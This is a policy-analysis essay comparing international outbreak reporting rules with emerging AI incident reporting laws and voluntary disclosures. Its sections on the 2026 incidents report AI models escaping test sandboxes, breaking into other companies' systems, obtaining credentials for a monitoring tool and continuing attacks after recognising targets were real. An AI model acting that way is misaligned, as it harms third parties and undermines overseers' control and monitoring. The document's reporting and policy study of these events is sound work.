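The two governments settled in September 2023. USTR (2023) published their letters, in which India agreed to cut its tariffs on frozen turkey, cranberries and blueberries to 5% or 10%. It also agreed to a 5% tariff on frozen duck, at first only for hotels with three or more stars. The letters contain no commitment about bird flu. The Hindu reported that the governments notified the WTO of the settlement in March 2024, and USTR's *ICYMI* (2024) announced the first shipment of turkey under the lower tariff that November. Kanth (2023), in *WTO*, presented the deal as an Indian concession on market access, which seems right. The United States gained sales, partly for berry growers unconnected with the dispute, but no tribunal confirmed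 that India's bird-flu rules had become lawful.

The case is therefore weaker evidence of enforcement than the rulings suggest. WTO remedies also apply only to the future, so a government that lifts an unlawful ban by the compliance deadline owes nothing for the sales the ban prevented. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, which lets a losing government block most rulings by appealing. Unlike a large exporter, a small one probably can't keep a dispute going for twelve years.

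The litigation may also have discouraged governments from sharing risk assessments. India had informally shared a summary of its risk assessment with other governments in a WTO committee. The United States sent it to WOAH, apparently without telling India, and WOAH criticised it at a later meeting. The document then became evidence in the case. Bown and Hillman ask whether governments will share such material as freely in future. Consultations under the amended Article 43 are confidential, which avoids this problem.

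### The pork bans of 2009

The pork bans during the H1N1 influenza pandemic had even less scientific support than India's ban. Poultry can carry bird flu, but the 2009 virus was spreading from person to person. The WTO was one of the four international bodies that saw no reason to restrict trade in pork.

Regionalisation would not have fixed these bans. Russia, for example, banned pork from particular American states where people had fallen ill, but pork from those states was no more dangerous than any other pork. A restriction has to match how a disease spreads as well as where.

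No country brought a WTO case over the 2009 bans. Many of them ended within months, long before a panel could have ruled. India's ban, by contrast, had no end date, and the American poultry industry was large and well organised enough to press the US government to challenge it. WTO litigation is most useful against lasting restrictions like India's. It offers little to a government deciding whether to report an outbreak, because that government mainly fears losses over the next few months.

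### Do exporters report bird flu more readily?

Bown and Hillman think WOAH's standards encourage reporting. Under the code as it stood during the dispute, a country that reported only low pathogenic bird flu should have faced no import bans unless the importer produced scientific evidence of its own. It therefore had little reason to hide the disease. If India had been able to keep its ban, other countries might have stopped reporting mild strains or even stopped looking for them.

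This argument about incentives is plausible, but Bown and Hillman do not test it. The United States kept reporting mild strains during India's ban, but it sold so little poultry to India that it had almost nothing to lose there.

Highly pathogenic strains are a harder test, because importers may lawfully restrict trade over them. The SPS Agreement was already in force when business interests in East Asia pressed veterinary officials to delay declaring H5N1 outbreaks in 2003 and 2004, so the rules did not remove the fear of losses. In 2014 and 2015 the United States reported a series of highly pathogenic outbreaks, and its farmers had to kill more than 50 million chickens and turkeys. Some trading partners banned poultry from the whole country, while the European Union restricted only the affected zones.

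Importers still responded differently a decade later. In May 2025 Brazil, the world's largest chicken exporter, reported its first outbreak of highly pathogenic bird flu on a commercial farm. Exports from the whole country to China and the European Union stopped, while Japan restricted only the affected area. Brazil declared itself free of the disease in June, after 28 days without another outbreak on a commercial farm, the minimum period in WOAH's code. China did not lift its ban until November. Brazil reported the outbreak knowing that some customers would stop buying, but such a large exporter could hardly have hidden it for long.

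In 2021 WOAH also stopped requiring countries to report low pathogenic strains, except those that have seriously harmed people or suddenly become more virulent. This protects countries from bans like India's, but it gives other governments less information.

Regionalisation probably makes reporting easier for exporters with enough vets, laboratories and records to prove that a zone is free of disease. There seems to be no good estimate of how much easier. A useful start would be to compare reporting delays between countries whose main customers regionalise and those whose main customers don't.

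### Restrictions based on exposure

Economists have worked out when an import ban is worth its cost. Bown and Hillman describe a model by Carol McAusland and Christopher Costello in which a government can inspect imports and charge a tariff on them. The best tariff equals the cost of inspection plus the expected damage from infected goods that inspectors miss.

Suppose it costs $20 to inspect a consignment, one consignment in 1,000 is infected and gets through, and each of these does $50,000 of damage. The expected damage is $50 per consignment, so the tariff should be $70. If only one in 100,000 gets through from a cleaner region of the same country, the tariff for that region should be $20.50. A ban is like a tariff so high that nobody will pay it, and it makes sense only if the expected damage exceeds everything buyers and sellers gain from the trade. Saggi and Wu reach a similar conclusion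 with their own model in *Trade and Agricultural Disease*, finding that outright bans are generally excessive.

The same reasoning applies to travellers. A government could restrict people according to where in a country they had been, or whether they had met a patient, instead of by nationality. Africa CDC asked for something similar when it proposed that the United States follow up travellers from Uganda according to their exposure. This approach would greatly reduce *C*, the cost of restrictions in the reporting model, because an outbreak in one province would no longer stop people from the rest of the country travelling. The US CDC's advice to Americans already distinguished between Congolese provinces, so the agency had enough information to try it.

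The main objection is that people are harder to trace than poultry. A shipment of chicken has papers showing which farm it came from, but a traveller may hide a visit to an affected province or cross a border without leaving a record, as CDC feared travellers from the DRC were doing through Uganda. The model's result also differs for a new and lethal virus, because the expected damage from one missed case could be enormous.

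Poor countries also face the problem that Article 6 of the SPS Agreement requires the exporter to prove that a zone is free of disease, which a country with weak surveillance often can't do. WOAH partly solves this for a few animal diseases, though not bird flu, by examining a country's evidence and officially recognising the country as free of the disease. WHO could do the same for provinces during an outbreak, so that cautious governments wouldn't have to rely on the reporting country's own claims.

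### Clearer criteria for allowed measures

In *Protecting International Travelers During the Pandemic*, the legal scholar Fernando Dias Simões argues for making the existing rules more precise. The paper cites WHO's count of 143 countries that closed their borders during COVID-19, and proposes "visible markers about how and when" states may go beyond WHO's advice. The markers need not be binding. The idea is that governments are more likely to follow a rule if everyone can see when they are breaking it.

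For instance, WHO could state in advance that a few imported Ebola cases with no local spread do not justify an entry ban. A health minister deciding whether to report such cases would then have a better idea of what to expect. *C* would fall if other governments followed the guidance. Even if some did not, the outcomes the minister fears most might become less likely.

Governments have so far resisted precise limits on travel and trade restrictions. They would not accept them in 2005, and the 2024 amendments left the conditions in Article 43 unchanged. Their reasons are partly selfish, but they also have a legitimate concern that a rule written with Ebola in mind could forbid a useful measure against the next respiratory virus. Separate guidance for each known disease, updated regularly like WOAH's code, would reduce that problem but would not help with a new disease.

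Dias Simões also wants human rights to count for more when governments weigh health against freedom of movement. This would help some travellers, especially citizens whose own government stops them from coming home. It would do less for the people entry bans usually affect, because human rights treaties do not give a general right to enter a foreign country.

### Expiry dates, reviews and sanctions

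Another proposal, in Goldfarb's *The Phase-Out and Sunset of Travel Restrictions in the International Health Regulations* (2016), borrows from American tax law. It would combine a "sunset" clause, which ends a restriction on a fixed date unless someone renews it, with a "phase-out", which reduces the restriction's effect as circumstances change.

The American ban on travellers from Uganda in 2026 suggests that expiry dates achieve little on their own. Each order lasted 30 days, but the government kept renewing the ban. If the ban had instead been tied to conditions in Uganda, ending automatically after the country had gone 42 days without a patient, it would have lapsed on 27 August. The October renewal was due to keep it in force until about 10 November, roughly 75 days later.

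Such a rule would lower *C* and give a government more reason to contain an outbreak quickly, since success would bring a known reward. WOAH's 28-day period already does this for poultry exporters, though Brazil's experience with China shows that importers may take much longer to lift restrictions. The main objection, which CDC made about Uganda, is that a country can be free of a disease while infected people from a neighbour keep passing through it. An automatic end date would need an exception for this, which governments could easily abuse.

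Mandatory review by an outside body would be stronger, because the government that imposed the ban would no longer decide whether it was justified. Expert panels raised both this idea and sanctions after the 2014 Ebola epidemic. If governments expected to face consequences for unjustified bans, they might impose fewer.

Enforcing the penalty would be difficult. The WTO lets the injured country restrict trade with the offender, but Uganda could not hurt the United States much by buying fewer American goods, and would harm its own consumers by trying. India's dispute also shows how long a determined government can delay. Fines payable to WHO would not depend on weak countries retaliating, but states would have to agree to pay them, and they have shown no sign of wanting to.

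Some people would instead penalise governments that fail to report or prepare. One proposal would have the International Monetary Fund consider readiness for outbreaks in its country reports, because a bad report makes borrowing more expensive. This could push a finance ministry to pay for laboratories. But in the reporting model, heavier penalties for concealment do not discourage governments from staying ignorant of outbreaks.

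### Graded alerts

WHO makes the same declaration, a PHEIC, for very different events. Some governments and experts have therefore wanted a lower level of alert, which would let WHO draw attention to an outbreak and mobilise help without implying that the whole world is in danger. In January 2020, WHO's Emergency Committee on COVID-19 asked it to consider an intermediate level. When negotiating the 2024 amendments, governments rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC and added only a higher level, the pandemic emergency.

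A lower alert might reduce both *C* and experts' reluctance to declare anything, which was a problem during the 2019 Ebola epidemic. But it could also give governments an earlier excuse for restrictions. The evidence so far is discouraging, since the American ban came the day after Tedros made clear in May 2026 that Ebola was not a pandemic emergency.

When WOAH's code separated mild strains of bird flu from dangerous ones, it also specified what importers could do about each. WHO could similarly attach a list of reasonable travel measures to each alert level and leave entry bans off the list for the lowest. Without such limits, adding a new level would do little to change how ministers respond.

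### Paying countries that report

In *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, the legal scholar Morten Broberg (2020) favors increasing the benefits of reporting. Broberg points out that a country that reports and contains an outbreak pays for the work and loses trade and tourism, while every other country benefits. He proposes rewarding the weakest states for complying with the IHR, along with money for surveillance and medical staff whom WHO could deploy at short notice.

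The reporting model gives a rough idea of how large a reward would have to be. If a government receives a payment *R* when it reports, reporting is at least as good as concealment when

R ≥ (1 − q)C − (A + G + qP)

In the invented example used earlier, restrictions cost 100. If the chance of discovery is 0.5, a payment of 5 is enough to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance is 0.3, the payment must be at least 31. Both payments are far below 100 because the government would suffer some of that loss anyway if others discovered the outbreak. A payment can also make it worthwhile to look for disease. At a chance of discovery of 0.6, the government does better by 10 if it never finds the outbreak, so a payment greater than 10 plus the cost of surveillance would make looking the better choice.

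In practice nobody knows a government's chance of hiding an outbreak, so a fund would have to pay many countries that would have reported anyway. Full compensation for losses would be even harder to calculate. After Omicron, for example, nobody could properly separate the bans' effect on South African tourism from the virus's. Broberg accepts that the proposal would need substantial and continuous funding. The governments that impose bans, which now pay nothing for doing so, would presumably have to provide much of it.

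Payments can also depend on how far an outbreak spreads instead of how early a country reports it. From 2017 to 2021, the World Bank ran the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a fund for the poorest countries that included insurance against major outbreaks. The insurance paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, after the disease had spread worldwide. It paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in the DRC in 2018, because too few people had died in a second country. The insurance money was for responding to disease, not for replacing lost trade, and a government that reported early and contained its outbreak would have received none of it.

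Payments to poultry farmers are better designed. When bird flu reaches an American farm, the government pays for the birds it orders destroyed, whether healthy or sick, but not for birds that have already died. A farmer who delays reporting loses money as more birds die. Farmers who expect payment may take fewer precautions, so the government has made some payments conditional on measures to keep the virus out. A fund for countries could copy both features by paying more for earlier reports and requiring a basic level of surveillance.

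### Guaranteed vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement

Of the possible rewards for reporting, vaccines have the best evidence. More African countries reported meningitis after WHO began supplying subsidised vaccine to those that could show they had an epidemic. In the model, guaranteeing vaccines in this way increases *A*, the value of the aid that a report brings. The guarantee works only if a vaccine exists, and none was approved for the Ebola virus that struck the DRC in 2026. It also matters less to a country that mainly fears losing a tourist season.

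The 2024 amendments to the IHR move slightly in this direction. They require WHO to help countries get fair access to vaccines, medicines and tests during an emergency, and they create a mechanism to coordinate funding. But they do not create the new fund that developing countries had wanted, and governments have to support WHO's work only as far as their laws and resources allow.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is more ambitious. Under it, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. This addresses the complaint that led Indonesia to stop sharing bird-flu samples in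 2006.

The arrangement has weaknesses as an incentive to report early. WHO would distribute the supplies according to risk and need, so the country that reported the outbreak would have no special claim to them. The 20% commitment also applies only in a pandemic emergency. It would not have covered the DRC or Uganda in 2026, and most outbreaks that a government might want to hide never reach that level.

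The agreement is not yet in force. It cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts an annex setting out how the sharing system will work, and 60 states must then ratify the agreement. It leaves the hardest questions to the annex, including what manufacturers must promise and when. Governments were still negotiating the annex in early 2026 and aimed to adopt it that May. The United States withdrew from the negotiations in January 2025.

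The agreement would do little about restrictions. It relies on the IHR for declaring emergencies and states that WHO gains no power to make countries ban or admit travellers. A government that reported an outbreak could hope for more help with the disease but would have no new protection against entry bans.

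## Who must report AI incidents, and what has followed when they did?

Some governments now require AI incidents to be reported. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to doing so, although each law sets its own threshold. The duty to report falls mainly on developers, the companies that train AI models and release or operate them, whereas the IHR places it on states.

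In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, admitted that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed or confirmed similar cases. Probably no law required them to, so the cases help show what happens when a developer discloses an incident voluntarily, or when someone else discloses it first.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

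The main laws that require AI incident reports are the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act has one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

| | AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general models) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
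|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Not in practice before December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National regulator where the incident happened | The European Commission's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
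| Maximum fine for silence | Set by each member state | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
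- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Breaking into a company's computers counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Exposing personal data might qualify, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but companies and member states objected because the technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027 (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The postponed part of the Act includes the test for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a company could hardly breach Article 73 before then.

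Article 55 matters more for now. It covers general models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. The marked-up text of the Act from Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that it also applies to suppliers outside the EU, including American ones, if people in the EU use their systems' output.

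"Without undue delay" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 sets deadlines. Developers that sign have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it is bound only by the wording of the Act.

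California's threshold is much higher. The triggers that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises all involve actual harm. They include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires a developer to report, even if no one is harmed, when a model deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not apply if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

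According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. This resembles WHO's power to use unofficial sources, but the office has no equivalent of the 24-hour deadline for governments to reply to WHO.

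New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that made it similar to SB 53. The main difference in incident reporting is that developers will have 72 hours to report, instead of SB 53's 15 days.

No federal statute appears to override these state laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that have them, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. There was also no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Brown reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told *The Axios Show* in October 2026 that federal reviews of new models were still voluntary.

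### What happens to a report

A company that reports under SB 53 gets some protection from publicity. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Lawmakers and the governor can see them, though possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary starting in 2027. The AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

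However, confidentiality does not stop officials from acting on a report. A national regulator that receives one under Article 73 must take appropriate measures within seven days, which can include ordering the company to withdraw the system from sale. In California, the emergency office or the attorney general may pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government. The attorney general also brings the cases under SB 53, and the law does not bar using a company's report as evidence against it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the consequences of these reports unclear.

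There are reasonable arguments for leaving officials this freedom. A regulator that learns of a dangerous system should be able to stop it, and a company could otherwise escape liability for reckless conduct by reporting it. But the old bargain over outbreaks promised restraint in return for disclosure, at least on paper, and these laws require disclosure without that promise.

### The US–China channel

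No treaty like the IHR requires states to warn one another about AI. The closest thing is a communication channel between the United States and China. The White House announced it late on 25 September 2026, at the end of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions from the two governments, which agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government used "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) added only that the two sides would hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits in November.

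The U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a line for AI incidents, but not when to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other. A week later, Bessent still described a notification process as something he planned to propose, although he expected China to accept it.

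EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported Bessent's view that either side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident. But by mid-November, no public document had yet specified who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one.

According to Brown, Bessent also said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company. It is unclear from what has been published about the channel whether this would count as an incident, or which government should have alerted the other.

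The channel also seems to have a different purpose from the IHR. Journalists have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was meant to keep a misunderstanding from becoming a war. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A private channel could reduce that danger even if neither side is required to use it. It would do less for third countries, which have no access to it.

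As far as the public record shows, the channel does not require either government to report, and it does not limit how a government may respond to a warning. If China reported that one of its models had escaped control, the United States could respond by banning Chinese models without contradicting anything in the announcement.

### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

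This promise is broader than the US–China channel because it includes companies, which usually learn of an incident before any government does. But it is a political declaration and creates no legal duty to report. It also does not appear to commit signatories to restraint towards a country or company that sends an alert. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, two of the four developers that had incidents to report in 2026.

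### Who spoke first in 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had accessed some of its internal datasets and credentials, according to Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (2026). Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). The models had broken out of the environment meant to contain them during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in before OpenAI identified the source.

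Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a real choice. After OpenAI's admission it began to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

- **23 July.** The review began, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.
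- **24 July.** It had found three cases in which Claude entered the real systems of other organisations.
- **27 July.** It notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had helped run the tests.
- **30 July.** It published its account.

The earliest intrusions dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. In the reporting model's terms, the probability of discovery was low, at least for these two cases. Anthropic might have avoided the whole subject by staying silent, and in that sense it had more to lose by disclosing than OpenAI did with its first admission.

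But once OpenAI had admitted to an escape during a test, journalists and officials were bound to ask other developers about similar cases. Anthropic had apparently not searched its records for such cases before then. Similarly, a country may find an outbreak only after its neighbour reports one.

Anthropic had added a fourth case by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. That count excludes another intrusion that British government testers reported. In July, Anthropic thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet and the models had been told they were in a simulation. But in September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

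Meta was less forthcoming. The Information published *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* as an exclusive in early August. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the company's model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a full retrospective after an investigation. Meta did not name the victim. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague.

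Google was the last of the four developers to confirm an incident. In September it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to the blogger and programmer Willison (2026). The intrusions happened during a test that Irregular ran, and Irregular had also been involved in the incidents at the other three developers. Anthropic had named Irregular on 30 July, which gave people a reason to ask about Irregular's other clients, but Google did not confirm its incident until almost two months later. It is unclear when Google found out.

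OpenAI later disclosed another case, in which one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service in June. The service publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

### Whether the law required these disclosures

SB 53 probably did not require any developer to report these cases. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining trigger is deception of the developer. OpenAI's case comes closest to meeting it, because the models communicated with one another without OpenAI's knowledge and obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Lawyers could dispute whether that was deception, whether it materially increased a catastrophic risk, and whether the test was designed to provoke it.

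It is also unclear whether the AI Act required the companies to report. The code of practice mentions serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the four listed harms. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and some of the models involved were unreleased. The companies may have reported to the AI Office anyway, but outsiders would not necessarily know because such reports are confidential.

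These laws mostly cover disasters, and the cases of 2026 were closer to warnings. The IHR also cover events that only might become emergencies. In a letter about the Meta case, US senators called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations before "a more consequential incident" occurred (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). OpenAI asked California to toughen a safety law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*.

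### What followed for OpenAI

OpenAI faced the heaviest legal pressure. Fifteen State attorneys general (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in early August about what they called its "unprecedented and alarming misconduct". Based on facts "already in the public record", they thought the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and they asked it to preserve documents.

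Later that month the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI for records. The subpoena defines the events under investigation partly by citing OpenAI's own blog post about them, so in that limited sense the state used the company's disclosure against it. The Next Web found that six of the subpoena's sixteen requests repeated the attorneys general's letter almost word for word. The state also requested the names of OpenAI employees who had raised safety concerns. Investigators may only want them as witnesses, but an employee could reasonably find the request alarming.

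The attorneys general objected to what OpenAI's models did and to the lack of safeguards, and Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI suffered mainly for its candour. If OpenAI had stayed silent and someone else had identified the company, the attorneys general would have had at least as much reason to investigate, and they could also have accused it of a cover-up.

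OpenAI's second disclosure is a better test. On 26 August it published a technical report that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), contained several damaging admissions:

- About a month before the end of June, an internal team had seen agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided not to stop the test.
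- The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and had also entered systems belonging to users of two other services.
- They had broken into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.
- Some of OpenAI's training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

Little of this was public before, and some of it would help anyone trying to prove negligence. OpenAI published it in the same week as the subpoena. Investigators may have obtained most of these facts anyway, in which case OpenAI gained by presenting them itself. Since the investigations had already begun, it is hard to tell how much the report added to OpenAI's legal trouble.

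Other costs came from fixing the problem. OpenAI paused some work on its models, delayed the release of its Astra model and rewrote its safety framework. These steps may have cost more than the lawyers did, but OpenAI took them because of the break-in, and a developer that found the same fault and kept quiet should have taken them too.

### How the others fared

The known reactions do not show that companies were punished for candour, or that Anthropic, which volunteered its cases within a week of finding them, fared worse than Google. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, and the senators' letter concerned Meta, which had said much less than either OpenAI or Anthropic. But four companies are too few for a firm comparison, and the incidents differed. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and hit a company that many programmers use, whereas Anthropic's models had an open connection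 that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about.

Constellation Research questioned Anthropic's motives in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, which continued "Real worry or marketing?" The suspicion has some basis, because a report that a model can break into real companies also advertises its capability. Anthropic also used its post to explain how its cases differed from OpenAI's, and most of the differences favoured Anthropic. But marketing doesn't explain well why Anthropic disclosed that one model kept attacking after it recognised that the target was real, or that the most serious case exposed credentials and several hundred rows of a company's live data.

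By the time Google confirmed its cases, such news had become almost routine. Willison joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as if breaking into companies were another test for comparing models. The first developer to disclose probably gets most of the attention, and later ones can describe their cases as an industry problem. Meta's spokesperson did this within about two weeks of OpenAI's admission.

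Some evidence suggests that disclosure earned trust. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage, although his company was the victim. He argued that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", though he also had a commercial reason to say so, since Hugging Face's business depends on openness in AI. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, and events support that praise, because OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to find intrusions that at least two of its victims had missed.

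Anthropic also did more to make its account easier to believe. It promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of one case and was arranging for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review all the transcripts. Outsiders can't check Meta's short statement in this way.

The reactions of customers and investors are much harder to establish. None of the four companies appears to have published figures on business lost or gained because of the disclosures. Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices would be a poor measure of how investors reacted to a few failed tests. The same admission could also lead one corporate customer to decide that Claude is too dangerous to use, and another to decide that a developer willing to report its own failures is the safest one to buy from.

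## Would penalties for disclosure discourage reports of AI incidents?

Penalties for disclosure would probably discourage some reports of AI incidents, mainly those that nobody outside the developer is likely to discover. Direct evidence is limited, because most reporting duties are new and nobody can count the incidents that developers did not disclose. The case for this conclusion rests on incentives, a few disclosures in 2026, and the experience of other industries, especially aviation.

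AI policy researchers raised the problem years before those disclosures. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that the downsides of sharing an incident, such as bad publicity, fall on the organisation that shares it, while everyone benefits from the information. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) called this a collective action problem, because a developer has less reason to share its incidents if it can't trust its competitors to share theirs. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) added that companies fear governments will leak their trade secrets.

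According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the public record under-represents developers' own failures where reporting is voluntary. This could be because developers are reluctant to report them, or because journalists can see misuse of a released product much more easily than a fault inside a laboratory.

### Proposals that borrow from outbreak reporting

Several writers have suggested the IHR as a model for AI. Woods (2026), in *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, wants the G20 governments to set up expert groups on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. These groups would write rules under which companies, researchers and governments could report risks quickly. Woods says the IHR, though flawed, let countries share information "without fear of ostracism or reprisal". That is the aim of the IHR, but Uganda and South Africa faced restrictions after reporting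 outbreaks.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adapts the IHR's short list of diseases that a state must always report. Its list for AI has three entries: a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone takes a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or the developer loses control of a model. It proposes alerting other countries to these events before anyone has confirmed harm, because there may be little time to act, the harm may be irreversible, and nobody can see both the original event and its consequences.

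Gomez and colleagues applied all eight of their criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither. This is a useful test of the definitions, but it can't show whether developers would apply them honestly, because the researchers already had the facts and risked nothing by escalating.

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* argues that governments could plan for an AI emergency without new institutions, using rules like those for WHO's emergency declarations and the treaties that require rapid notice of nuclear accidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also treats WHO's notification system as a precedent, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

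These proposals mostly concern the duty to notify. Apart from Woods's remark about reprisal, they contain little about the promise of restraint toward those who report. In outbreaks, states have kept that promise less well than the duty to notify.

### What a developer or a state could lose

In the reporting model for outbreaks, a government weighs what it gives up by staying silent against the restrictions it avoids. The model's five quantities have rough counterparts for AI. The table is an extrapolation from that model, which none of these proposals applies to AI.

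| Quantity | For a developer | For a state |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, the value of help | Advice on fixing the fault, credit for candour | Foreign help in finding and stopping the model |
| *C*, the cost of others' reactions | Lost sales, lawsuits, suspended models | Market bans, export controls, exclusion of its companies, advantage to rivals |
| *G*, the extra harm from concealment | The fault recurs because fewer people are working on it | The harm spreads at home |
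| *q*, the chance of discovery | A victim, employee or journalist finds out | Foreign victims or intelligence services find out |
| *P*, the penalty for concealment | Fines for silence, lost trust | Lost trust, suspicion that an accident was an attack |

A US order in June 2026 gives some idea of how large *C* can be. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a 12 June letter in which the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not separate citizens from foreigners, so it switched both models off worldwide. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to such models. The government let some vetted users use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on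 30 June.

There is no sign that a report by Anthropic prompted the order, so it isn't an example of a penalty for disclosure. But a developer deciding whether to report a dangerous fault now knows that its government can halt sales of a major product overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that the order hurt people defending computers against attack, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. The gain for competitors has no close parallel in outbreaks, because a travel ban on Uganda doesn't give a rival country a lasting technical lead.

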